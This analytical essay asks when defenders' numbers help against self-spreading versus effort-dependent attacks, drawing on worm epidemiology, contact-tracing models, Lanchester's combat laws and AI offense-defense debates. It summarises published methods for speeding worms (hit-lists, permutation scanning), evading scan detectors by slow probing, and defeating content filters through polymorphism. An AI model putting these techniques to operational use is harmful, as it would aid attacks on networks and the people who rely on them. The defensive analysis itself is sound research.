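# Self-spreading attacks, attacks that need continuing effort, and when defenders' numbers matter after launch

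## Two kinds of attack and the argument about defender numbers

Some attacks continue on their own once started, while others stop when the attacker does. A contagious disease keeps spreading even if whoever released it does nothing more, but a siege ends when the besieging army goes home. This difference affects how much defenders' numbers help, and until when, if many defenders face one attacker. That is an old question in security, and people now also ask it about artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to the study of the offense-defense balance, which is the relative cost or ease of carrying out a given attack and of defending against it.

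Two common views on whether defenders' numbers matter contradict each other. One is that a lone attacker, human or AI, should usually lose because it has too many opponents. The other is that the number of defenders doesn't matter wherever attack is easier than defense, because the attacker has to succeed only once.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage in computer security and nine for an offensive one. He notes that nearly everyone has a system to protect, while few people attack. Defenders also share what they learn. When one of them discovers a new attack technique, automatic updates soon allow antivirus programs elsewhere to recognize it. Attackers who share their tricks risk tipping off defenders who read the same forums. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument when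 he told Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones.

To argue the other side, Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that finds and closes a million possible ways in, and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If the defender has missed even one of those thousand, the attacker can get in. He adds that the argument holds only if the two AIs search somewhat at random, because a defender that finds everything the attacker finds leaves no gap.

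Put into numbers, the one-success argument is weaker than it sounds, at least where a target has several layers of protection. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, supposes that an attacker must get past n separate defenses, each of which fails with probability p, and that N attempts take place, all independent of one another. A single attempt gets through with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

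L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Even if each defense fails 43% of the time, ten of them keep the chance of a breach at about one in a thousand against five attempts. By the same formula, twenty keep it there against roughly 21,000 attempts. But n is the number of layers, not people, and ten thousand guards at the same door may amount to one layer. Some targets have hardly any layers. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in web servers, let outsiders read other users' private data with few further obstacles.

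The attackers in this formula also learn nothing from failure. If each defense stays broken once broken, the expected number of failed tries before all n are broken is only n(1 − p)/p, or about 13 for the ten poor defenses. The target's protection then depends on somebody noticing one of those tries and repairing the damage in time.

### Before launch and after it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two periods as one. The preparation phase comes before launch, when the attacker recruits, buys materials, studies the target and tests the weapon. The attack phase runs from launch until the harm is complete or somebody stops the attack.

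While an attack is being prepared, having more defenders helps against almost any kind of weapon. The attacker has to go unnoticed at every step, and one supplier, colleague or network monitor who notices may be enough to end the plot. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of noticing, the chance that none of them does is only about 5%.

Having many defenders doesn't always help. If all 300 look for the same sign, an attacker who hides it can evade them all. None of them may be able to see work done in a private room. Attackers may also come to need less time to prepare. Intrusions into computer networks often pass through stages that depend on one another, and Lohn suggests that the long timelines help explain why states plant their tools in foreign infrastructure during peacetime. If AI cut months of this work to days or weeks, defenders would have less warning.

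Once an attack has launched, the attacker may already have had the one success the argument is about. What another thousand defenders can do at that point depends on what keeps the harm going.

### Self-spreading, effort-dependent and one-shot attacks

A one-shot attack, such as throwing a brick through a window or setting off a bomb, does its harm almost at once. Defenders might have stopped it beforehand, but afterwards even a hundred of them can only help repair the damage.

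An effort-dependent attack continues only while the attacker keeps supplying people, machines, money or attention. For example, someone who blocks a shop's phone line by calling all day has to keep calling. The same is true of invasions, floods of junk traffic against a website, and intrusions in which a hacker works by hand inside a company's network. Defenders end the attack if they can block its source or outlast it, so having more defenders clearly helps.

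In a self-spreading attack, the victims or captured machines produce further cases without more work by the attacker. A cold spreads through an office the same way, though nobody intends it. The computer equivalent is a worm, which *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) defines as a program that propagates itself across a network by exploiting flaws in widely used services. Copies of a worm that are already running continue to run even if the attacker is arrested.

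In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote that a bomb goes off only once, whereas one robot able to copy itself can become many. He thought runaway copying inside computer networks was mostly a nuisance, but that view holds up poorly now that hospitals and power grids depend on those networks.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that biological agents spread on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require someone to organize large numbers of people very quickly. On this view, having many defenders is partly a burden, because each of them is also a possible victim whom the response has to reach.

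Real attacks mix the classes. A botnet is a collection of captured machines that a controller directs. Its software may spread by itself, but the machines may do little harm until the controller uses them to send junk mail or flood a website. Weaver and colleagues describe several worms of this sort. Code Red II left a back door through which anyone with a web browser could run commands on an infected machine, and software associated with the Sobig worm turned infected machines into relays for spammers. Defenders against such an attack have to cut off the controller and remove the infections, and may manage one without the other. For instance, they can cut off the controller with a sinkhole, a server they run to receive traffic that infected machines would otherwise send to the attacker. This doesn't remove the infections or fix the flaw that let them in.

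Ransomware that travels as a worm combines the classes differently. It spreads automatically, but it finishes encrypting each machine's files quickly, so each infection is like a small one-shot attack. Stopping the spread protects machines that haven't been infected yet, but it doesn't restore files that are already encrypted.

### Bostrom's bombs and germs

Two thought experiments in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* show most clearly how much the class of an attack can matter. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, and he asks whether the urn also holds a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

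Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

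In the case Bostrom calls "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill takes the same time to make a biological agent, and releasing it once in one place is enough to kill billions. Bostrom doubts that the bombs would quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities might well escape. The biological agent would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

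Suppose that twenty teams attempt an attack, and that the police have a 90% chance of stopping each one, whether it uses a bomb or a biological agent. With bombs, two go off on average, and the police prevent nine tenths of the destruction. With the biological agent, there is an 88% chance that at least one team gets through, and if one does, stopping the others makes very little difference.

Bostrom calls the people who would do such a thing the "apocalyptic residual". They would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, so threats of punishment do not deter them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which means more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. He guesses that halving their number would cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how few of them would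 be enough.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare and that people with the motive seldom have the skill. Amodei agrees that this has been true in the past, and thinks skill and motive may even be negatively correlated, since someone able to build a plague usually has a career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will supply the skill to people who have only the motive. He concedes that they might still lack the patience, because the work would take months even with an AI as guide. That seems a real obstacle for a disturbed loner, but much less of one for an organized group.

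Bostrom arrives at stopping attacks before launch largely by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails if others can repeat the dangerous discovery, controlling materials fails if the ingredients are everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who would attack regardless of punishment. That leaves policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. The system would have to be in place beforehand, because a discovery could be misused within hours or days. Bostrom grants that it could help a despot, and he does not say that the world should build it, all things considered.

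His conclusion depends on his stipulation that one release is enough to kill billions. This assumes that every defense fails after launch. Whether a real pathogen would behave that way depends on vaccines, air filters, testing and how quickly people deploy them. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability ends once affordable protection exists. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik (2025) makes a similar argument against a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity. He argues that technology that strong would also give defenders powers far beyond today's, so we have to consider what happens when both sides have it. Amodei is more pessimistic about biology, where he expects prevention to remain the main defense until the technology improves, and more hopeful about cyberattacks.

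### What to ask once an attack has begun

Three terms help in comparing actual attacks with Bostrom's stipulation. The doubling time is how long the number of cases or infected machines takes to double. Ten cases that double every three days become about 10,000 in a month. The reproduction number is the average number of new cases that one case causes. If it is two, each round of infection is twice as large as the last. If it is one half, a hundred cases lead to fifty, then twenty-five, and the outbreak dies out even if nobody finds every case. Response capacity is the number of cases, machines or attackers that defenders can deal with per unit of time. A team that can clean 500 machines a day can keep up with an outbreak that infects 100 a day, but if the number of new infections doubles daily, the team falls behind within three days.

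More defenders usually means more response capacity, but whether that is enough depends partly on how fast the harm grows. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took roughly 12 hours to infect most of the machines it could reach. Weaver and colleagues estimate that a more efficient search for victims could have cut this to less than 15 minutes, which is too little time to bring in more defenders. They also note that worms of this type spread at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so fixing machines before the worm is launched slows its spread.

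Whether defenders can reach the harm also matters. A company can throttle file transfers or require human approval for risky actions on its own network, but it cannot do this on an infected computer in a stranger's house. Doctors cannot treat a patient whom nobody has tested, and spare capacity in one place may be useless in another.

The remaining question is whether defenders can copy one fix everywhere. The copies of a worm are alike, and Lohn observes that a target's defenses will typically stop all of them if they stop one. When every copy shares a flaw, finding it can help more than adding thousands of defenders. The famous example is the WannaCry worm of 2017, which had a kill switch, a built-in condition that made copies stop. Software updates and vaccine recipes travel almost as fast as a worm, but people still have to get the vaccine doses, and some hardware flaws are difficult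 to patch at all. Lohn worries that AI attack programs may become inventive enough to make every attempt different, so that a fix for one might not stop the next.

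## Models of self-spreading attacks: growth, delay and limited response

A few simple equations show how much extra defenders help once a self-spreading attack is under way.

### Growth until the targets run out

Let I be the number of infected people or machines, and suppose that each of them produces new cases at a constant rate r. Then

dI/dt = rI

and the number after time t is I₀eʳᵗ, where I₀ is the number at the start. The doubling time is ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. For a disease that doubles every three days, r is 0.23 per day.

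Real outbreaks slow down as victims become harder to find. If a worm picks addresses at random, and a fraction a of the vulnerable machines already carry it, only 1 − a of its successful hits land on a fresh machine. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, wrote this as

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

where K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and takes over per hour at the start. The solution is the logistic curve,

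a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has half of its possible victims. Well before T the curve is almost exponential, with r equal to K, and well after T it flattens out near 100%. The model leaves out firewalls, differences in speed between machines, and people who fix their machines during the outbreak.

The three researchers fitted the curve to Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They used the number of probes per hour that reached one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Each copy chose addresses at random, so the number of probes reaching one site rose in proportion to the total number of infected machines. A value of K = 1.8 per hour matched the data reasonably well.

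Code Red stopped spreading at midnight (UTC) on July 19, as it was programmed to, when it had already found most of the servers it was going to find. It survived on some machines with wrong clocks and began spreading again on August 1, with a K of about 0.7. The code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues attributed the lower K to repairs, which had cut the number of vulnerable machines to slightly under 40% of the original number in the 11 days after the first outbreak.

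They also described how an attacker could build a faster worm. Code Red spent most of its time reaching the first 10,000 or so machines. An attacker could skip that stage by collecting a "hit-list" of 10,000 to 50,000 likely victims before release, with each copy passing half of its list to the next machine it infected. The copies could then divide up the remaining addresses to avoid trying the same ones twice. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that used both methods and made 100 probes a second infected nearly all of them in about 15 minutes.

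With a list of every likely victim, a worm wouldn't need to search for targets. If each copy infects ten more servers, the worm can reach three million in seven rounds, which the researchers estimated could take less than 30 seconds. Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, estimated that a carefully designed version could infect a million machines in under two seconds. Both figures are calculations about worms that nobody had built at the time.

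The nearest real case was Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. It fitted into a single network packet, so it could send copies without waiting for replies, which Code Red had to do. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Its growth followed the logistic curve until its own traffic congested the networks it was spreading through. Many sites began filtering out the worm within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late and protected almost no one.

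The published doubling times are longer than the estimated growth rates imply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues give 37 minutes for Code Red, but K = 1.8 implies 23. They give 8.5 seconds for Slammer, but also estimate that each copy infected about seven machines a minute, which implies doubling every 6 seconds. The 8.5 seconds looks more like the time one copy needed to find one victim. The same group fitted a similar rate of 6.7 a minute in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003). The shorter doubling times would leave defenders less time to respond.

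### Defenders with a fixed capacity

Now suppose that defenders can clear c cases per unit of time, for example by cleaning machines or isolating patients, and that c stays the same however large the outbreak becomes. While there are still plenty of targets,

dI/dt = rI − c

The outbreak shrinks if rI is less than c and grows if rI is more than c, so the tipping point is at I = c/r. That is about 1.44 times the number of cases that defenders can clear in one doubling time. The full solution is

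I(t) = c/r + (I₀ − c/r)eʳᵗ

The gap between the current number and the tipping point therefore grows exponentially, whether the number starts above or below it. For example, if a disease doubles every three days and a health service can clear 100 cases a day, the tipping point is 433 cases. If the service starts at 400 cases, the outbreak is over in about 11 days. If it starts at 450, a month later there are about 18,000.

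How late can defenders start and still win? If the outbreak grows unopposed from I₀ cases, they need to begin while I₀eʳᵗ is still below c/r, so the last useful moment is

t* = (1/r) ln(c/(rI₀))

The deadline depends on the logarithm of the capacity c, so having ten times as many defenders always extends it by (ln 10)/r, or 3.3 doubling times. That is about 28 seconds for Slammer, two hours for Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, and ten days for a disease that doubles every three days. A thousand times as many defenders would extend the deadline by only ten doubling times, which is 85 seconds for Slammer and a month for the disease.

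Ten days might well matter to a health ministry waiting for test kits, but nobody can do much with an extra 28 seconds unless the response is automatic. The attacker can also cancel the gain by starting with ten times as many infected machines, which a hit-list makes fairly easy.

Slowing the spread gives the health service more extra time than adding staff does. If cases start from one and double every three days, a service that clears 100 a day has 26 days to begin. With ten times the staff, it has 36 days. With the original staff and a doubling time of six days, it has almost 59.

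Capacity may also grow over time. Suppose it grows exponentially at a rate g. If g is less than r, the tipping point rises from c/r to c/(r − g), where c is now the capacity at the start. If g is at least as large as r, there is no tipping point, and defenders eventually catch up with an outbreak of any size, though perhaps not before it has reached all its potential victims. Capacity might grow this fast if it comes from automatic software updates, but not if it depends on the number of trained nurses.

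The capacity to respond can also shrink as an epidemic grows. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* (Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues, 2015) models a disease in which the sick need resources that only healthy people produce, so each new case increases demand for those resources and reduces their supply. If recovery takes more than a critical amount of resources, the epidemic grows out of control.

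The equation also leaves out chance, which matters a great deal when there are only a few cases. Large numbers of defenders help more when chance is included. Börner, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Explosive Transitions in Epidemic Dynamics*, studied a disease from which people recover at a rate γ, while defenders remove each infected person at an additional rate δ, up to a maximum of κ people per unit of time. The defenders reach full capacity once κ/δ people are infected at the same time. In most of the paper's examples γ and δ are equal, so defenders halve the reproduction number while they have spare capacity.

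A reproduction number of 1.8 then drops to 0.9, and the disease usually dies out. Bad luck can still carry it past the defenders' capacity, but Börner and colleagues show that the chance of this falls exponentially as capacity grows. A gambler faces the same problem when playing at slightly losing odds and hoping to reach a target before going broke. For a reproduction number of 0.9, the standard formula gives a single case a 6% chance of growing to ten simultaneous cases, and about three chances in a million of growing to a hundred. But defenders must be at work from the first case, and their methods must bring the reproduction number below one, which halving can't do if it starts above two.

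### Lowering the reproduction number in advance

Vaccination before an outbreak directly reduces its growth. If one case would infect an average of R₀ others when nobody is immune, and a fraction v of the population is fully immune, the average falls to R₀(1 − v). This reproduction number is below one if v is more than 1 − 1/R₀. For R₀ = 3, slightly more than two thirds of people need immunity. At 80% immunity, the reproduction number is 0.6, and a thousand cases cause about 1,500 more in total. Ten thousand cases would also die out, because in this simple model there is no number of cases above which the outbreak starts to grow.

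Patching alone does less against worms. An infected machine doesn't recover by itself and may keep searching for victims for months, so having fewer vulnerable machines slows a worm but doesn't necessarily stop it. Code Red's return in August is an example. The reproduction number falls below one only if something cuts infected machines off before they find a victim.

Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, proposed containing worms inside a company's network by dividing it into small cells, sometimes of a single machine. Equipment at the edge of each cell monitors outgoing connections. Worms that search at random mostly try addresses where nothing answers, so the equipment blocks machines with many failed attempts. On traffic recorded at the internet connection of an organization with 6,000 machines, their method could stop a searching machine after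 fewer than ten attempts.

The number of victims per infected machine is then roughly the number of attempts it makes multiplied by the share of addresses that have a vulnerable machine. Suppose 65,536 vulnerable machines have random addresses in a private range of about 16.8 million. One address in 256 is a target, so an infected machine that makes ten attempts finds 0.04 victims on average, and the worm dies out.

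Every cell has its own guard, so blocking capacity grows with the number of infected cells. In the equation, defenders remove a fixed share of I instead of a fixed number c. Having many defenders helps here after launch, provided they are already in the right places.

A worm can still evade the detector by searching slowly enough to stay below its limit. Weaver and colleagues consider a network of 65,536 addresses with 256 vulnerable machines, and a worm that aims half of its attempts at that network. If the detector allows one attempt per second, infections double every 8.5 minutes. If it allows only one per minute, they double every 8.5 hours, which gives people time to step in. A single infected machine outside the system, trying ten addresses a second, could search the whole network in under two hours.

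A large outbreak can persist even when the reproduction number is below one. *The Failure of R 0* describes models in which a small outbreak dies out while a large one of the same disease, with the same reproduction number, persists. One possible cause is limited treatment. In *Analysis of an SEIR Epidemic Model with Saturated Incidence*, the same effect occurs when treatment capacity is low enough that patients have to wait. Adding capacity can then determine whether the outbreak ends, but ending it is much easier before the waiting list forms.

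### Containing a worm across the internet

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) studied what it would take to stop a worm across the whole internet after its release. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm like Code Red that made ten probes a second. They ran each setting at least 100 times and recorded the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours. Because a few lucky hits early on can make a worm spread much faster than average, they reported the level that 95% of runs stayed below. They counted a defense as completely effective if that level was no more than 1%.

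They compared blacklisting, which blocks traffic from infected machines one address at a time, with content filtering, which blocks any message that contains the worm's code. Even with every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes of each infection, whereas content filtering could take up to two hours from the start of the outbreak.

The 20 minutes is roughly how long an infected machine takes, on average, to hit one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines when it probes ten of the 4.3 billion or so possible addresses each second. Blocking it sooner than that keeps the reproduction number below one. Content filtering stops the worm everywhere once the filter is ready, without having to catch each infected machine, because one description of the code fits every copy. Until then, the worm spreads freely. A polymorphic worm, which rewrites its own code in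 each copy, would take this advantage away. In the worst case, defenders would need a new description for every infected machine, and filtering would do no better than blacklisting.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time to react. To keep infections below 10% against a worm that made 100 probes a second, defenders had to react within three minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 probes a second, filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer was roughly comparable to this faster worm, since its copies averaged about 4,000 probes a second early on but had only about a fifth as many machines to infect.

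All of this assumes that everyone takes part. To model partial participation, Moore and colleagues placed about 339,000 computers that Code Red had infected on a map of the July 2001 internet. They set the reaction time at two hours, which had been fast enough with full coverage.

- With filters at the edge of 75% of customer networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines.
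- With filters at the 40 largest internet providers, it reached less than 5%.

The defenders' position in the network mattered far more than their number. Filters on half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, could not keep even Code Red from infecting more than 10% of vulnerable computers. Filters at the 100 largest providers did much better, since most traffic passes through them. But even if those providers reacted in less than a second, they couldn't hold a worm that made 100 probes a second below 18%, because it could spread over the roughly 1% or less of routes that avoided all of them.

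The exact percentages apply to the internet of 2001 and to worms that search for targets at random, but the need for automation depends less on those conditions. In the real Code Red outbreak, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw.

### Contact tracing that falls behind

Epidemic models are a good test of the fixed-capacity equation because contact tracing takes a lot of labor. Health workers ask each patient whom they have met, find those people, and get them to stay at home, so each case adds several people to follow up.

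Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, simulated 6,507 outbreaks of a disease like COVID-19, whose cases doubled about every three days early in the pandemic. Health workers who could keep 800 contacts under observation ran out of capacity after 13.9 days on average, and those who could observe 8,000 ran out after 22.5 days. Ten times the capacity gained 8.6 days, close to the ten days that the simple equation predicts. The chance of ever reaching the limit fell only from 81.2% to 76.8%.

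If capacity had no limit, the tracing effort would grow with the outbreak. *Controlling COVID-19 via test-trace-quarantine* simulates tracing among 30,000 people without such a limit. More infections lead to more diagnoses, and so to more traced contacts and more people in quarantine. The same tracing program held the reproduction number near one whether it would otherwise have been 2.0, 2.5 or 3.1.

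When the response is limited, this feedback reverses. In the fixed-capacity equation, the growth rate per case is r − c/I, which rises towards r as the outbreak grows. The effect is stronger in more detailed models. Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, simulated ten million people with 1,000 tests a day. Once suspected cases outnumbered tests, some infected people had to wait and infected others in the meantime. That raised the reproduction number and produced still more suspected cases, so the epidemic grew faster than exponentially. The researchers saw signs of the same thing in Italy's second wave of COVID-19.

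In their model, testing and tracing stopped the outbreak if the basic reproduction number was below about 2.5, but just above that, about half of the population caught the disease. Having ten times as many tests did not change the main features of the results.

Yet a fairly small difference in capacity can sometimes decide whether an outbreak is contained. In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) modeled a country of 80 million where tracing was barely keeping the disease stable. They then added 4,000 undetected cases, most of them within one week, to represent people bringing the virus home from their holidays. Tracers regained control when they could handle up to 718 new cases a day, but not when they could handle only 470.

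This is consistent with the result about ten times the defenders. Extra capacity only delays an outbreak that is already growing steadily. It may be enough against a temporary surge in an outbreak that is otherwise under control, since the surge fades if tracers can work through the cases. Contreras and colleagues also found that surges the tracers could manage individually could overwhelm them if they came too close together.

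These sharp tipping points partly reflect the simplifying assumption that tracing works perfectly well up to a limit and then suddenly stops working. In *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine*, Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa (2024) let tracing efficiency decline smoothly as the workload rises. The epidemic still speeds up as tracing weakens, but only moderately. A gradual decline seems more realistic for a health service, where staff get slower and skip steps long before they stop tracing altogether. It also means there may be no clear warning when tracing begins to fail.

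### Searching for a shared weakness

Extra defenders also make it likelier that somebody finds a weakness common to every copy, such as WannaCry's kill switch. Suppose that such a weakness exists, and that each of n searchers has an independent probability p of finding it in the time available. They all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

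This is the attacker's one-success argument applied to defenders. If p is 0.001, a lone searcher is almost certain to fail. A hundred searchers have a 9.5% chance of at least one success, a thousand have 63%, and ten thousand have 99.995%.

Adding searchers is even more useful for the time it saves. If each searcher has a 0.001 chance of success per hour, a hundred searchers need about ten hours on average, a thousand need one hour, and ten thousand need six minutes. Code Red, doubling every 37 minutes, would grow from one infected machine to tens of thousands in ten hours, but to only about three in one hour. Slammer would probably have reached most of its victims even within six minutes.

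One of the formula's two conditions is that the attack has a shared weakness to find. If it has none, p is zero and ten thousand searchers do no better than one. If the probability that a weakness exists is q, the chance of success is q(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ), which can never exceed q. Failed searches also lower the estimated probability that a weakness exists. If it was 50% at first, it falls to about 27% after a thousand searchers find nothing.

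The other condition is that the searchers work independently. If the weakness is equally likely to be in any of a thousand places and each searcher has time to check one, searchers with the same training and tools may all check the same place. They could also do better than chance by dividing the places among themselves.

| Searchers | All check the same place | Each picks at random | They divide the places |
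|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% | 100% |

Real groups are somewhere in between. Ten thousand people who have only 20 different ideas among them count as 20 searchers, and their chance is about 2%.

Staniford and colleagues explain that the first version of the Code Red worm spread only linearly, and never took over many machines, because its random number generator always started from the same value. Each copy ran about a hundred searches at once, but every infected machine went through the same hundred or so lists of addresses in the same order, so new copies added almost nothing to the search. A version released six days later without the bug infected about 360,000 machines.

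An attacker can also give different copies different weaknesses. Suppose a worm has ten versions, each with its own flaw. A thousand independent searchers who each look for all ten flaws have only about a 1% chance of finding every one between them. Ten thousand searchers would almost certainly find them all if each had time to look for all ten. If they had to split into ten teams of a thousand, with each team looking for one flaw, the chance would again be about 1%.

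## Models of attacks that need continuing effort: when numbers win

Extra defenders mostly just delay an attack that grows by itself. They can do more against an attacker who has to keep supplying people or machines, because that supply is limited and defenders may be able to exceed it. How large a majority they need depends on how many of them can fight at once.

### Lanchester's two laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked this out for armies in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose that D defenders face A attackers in the open, and that anyone can shoot at anyone on the other side. If each attacker puts α defenders out of action per hour, and each defender puts δ attackers out of action, then

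dD/dt = −αA

dA/dt = −δD

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

δD² − αA² = constant

If the constant is positive, the attackers run out first. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

If 100 defenders fight 10 equally effective attackers, D² − A² starts at 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 and is still 9,900 when no attackers are left, so √9,900, or about 99.5, defenders survive on average. If each person puts one opponent out of action per hour, the fight ends in about six minutes.

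With swords, or in a narrow doorway, each attacker fights one defender at a time while the other 90 defenders wait. Each duel is equally likely to go either way, so on average both sides lose the same number and D − A stays constant. By the time all ten attackers are dead, they have killed ten defenders on average, and 90 survive. This pattern, called the linear law, also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because each shot is more likely to hit someone if the area is crowded.

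A thousand defenders would lose only 0.05 people on average if they could all fight at once. In duels they would still lose ten, because the extra 900 would only be waiting their turn.

How effective outnumbered attackers must be also depends on which law applies. For ten attackers to match a hundred defenders, each must be ten times as effective as a defender under the linear law and a hundred times as effective under the square law. Lanchester's own example is a machine gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen. Under the square law, replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 such gunners, rather than the 63 needed under the linear law, because enemy fire that used to fall on four riflemen now falls on one gunner, who lasts a quarter as long.

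He then considered 100 of these gunners fighting 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where neither side can pick out individuals, the gunners win. But if the riflemen advance and lose half their men on the way, the remaining 600 win at close range, since 600² is more than 16 × 100².

The larger side gets this benefit only if it arrives together. By the square law, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 met one after the other, because 50² = 40² + 30². Combined, the same two armies have nearly twice its strength. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that splitting a force into equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by the number of parts. If the hundred defenders came one at a time, their strength would be 100 × 1² = 100, the same as the ten attackers'.

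A large force may also fail to use its numbers even when it is all in one place. MacKay considers a small, very effective force surrounded by a huge, weak one. The small force has targets all around it, but most of the large force cannot use its weapons against the enemy. At least in the early stages, the small force does about as well as the linear law predicts, although it may still lose in the end.

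### How the laws fare against real battles

The best fit comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took in 1945 from about 21,500 Japanese defenders. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that the square law matched American troop numbers day by day. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the work and got an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the fitted equations, each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American, so the Americans needed roughly 2.3 times as many troops as the Japanese to be an even match, and they landed 3.4 times as many.

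This is weaker support than it looks, because Stymfal also got an R² of 0.90 with the linear law and 0.94 with a "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. Nobody has daily figures for Japanese losses, so the Japanese half of each curve was calculated from the equations.

Battles with daily records for both sides fit much worse. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fitted either battle well, and none consistently fitted better than the others. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, also rejected both of Lanchester's laws for the Ardennes. For the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War, Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, got the square law to fit only by treating the campaign as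 three separate battles. Assuming a constant number of casualties in each battle fitted just as well. They concluded that the law was neither proved nor disproved.

By the square law, the Soviet share of the losses at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, should have fallen on days when the Soviets had a larger numerical advantage. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, found that it rose. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected heavier losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. They also found that, for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers taking part.

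That last result suggests that the laws do badly because they depend on the number of people shooting, while the records give the number of people present. MacKay adds that the law describes a constant melee, in which nobody keeps good records, while well-recorded battles tend to be series of smaller engagements.

Other evidence doesn't support the square law either. In *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat does not follow it, even though Lanchester had aircraft in mind, and that attack and defense behave differently. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on historical combat, found that relative numbers and relative losses were related in much the same way in 1600–1900 as in 1904–1991, whereas Lanchester had argued that modern firearms changed the relationship.

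So the figure of 99.5 survivors is a poor forecast for any real fight, but comparing it with 90 shows how much the number of survivors depends on whether the other defenders can join in.

### An attacker who keeps sending more

Lanchester's basic equations give each side a fixed force. An attacker who brings in s new people or machines per hour changes the second equation to

dA/dt = s − δD

Engel added reinforcements to his model of Iwo Jima in the same way. The attacking force now shrinks only if δD, the defenders' response capacity, is greater than s.

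Suppose an attacker floods a website with junk traffic and can add 1,000 machines an hour, while each defender can block two an hour. Five hundred defenders would keep the number of attacking machines constant. Six hundred would reduce it by 200 an hour, enough to clear 10,000 machines in about two days. The defenders lose no people by blocking machines, so they can keep going as long as their employers pay them.

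Doubling the number of defenders doubles the supply, s, that they can hold off indefinitely. Against a self-spreading attack, it would extend their deadline by only one doubling time, because the captured machines provide the supply, which grows with the outbreak. An attacker who depends on continuing effort can also double s, but has to find the extra machines first.

### What happens when both sides grow

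Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask whether attack gets easier or harder as both sides invest more. They start from a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A and D are what the attacker and the defender invest, in money, soldiers or hours of work. S measures success, for example as territory taken or the number of soldiers who get through.

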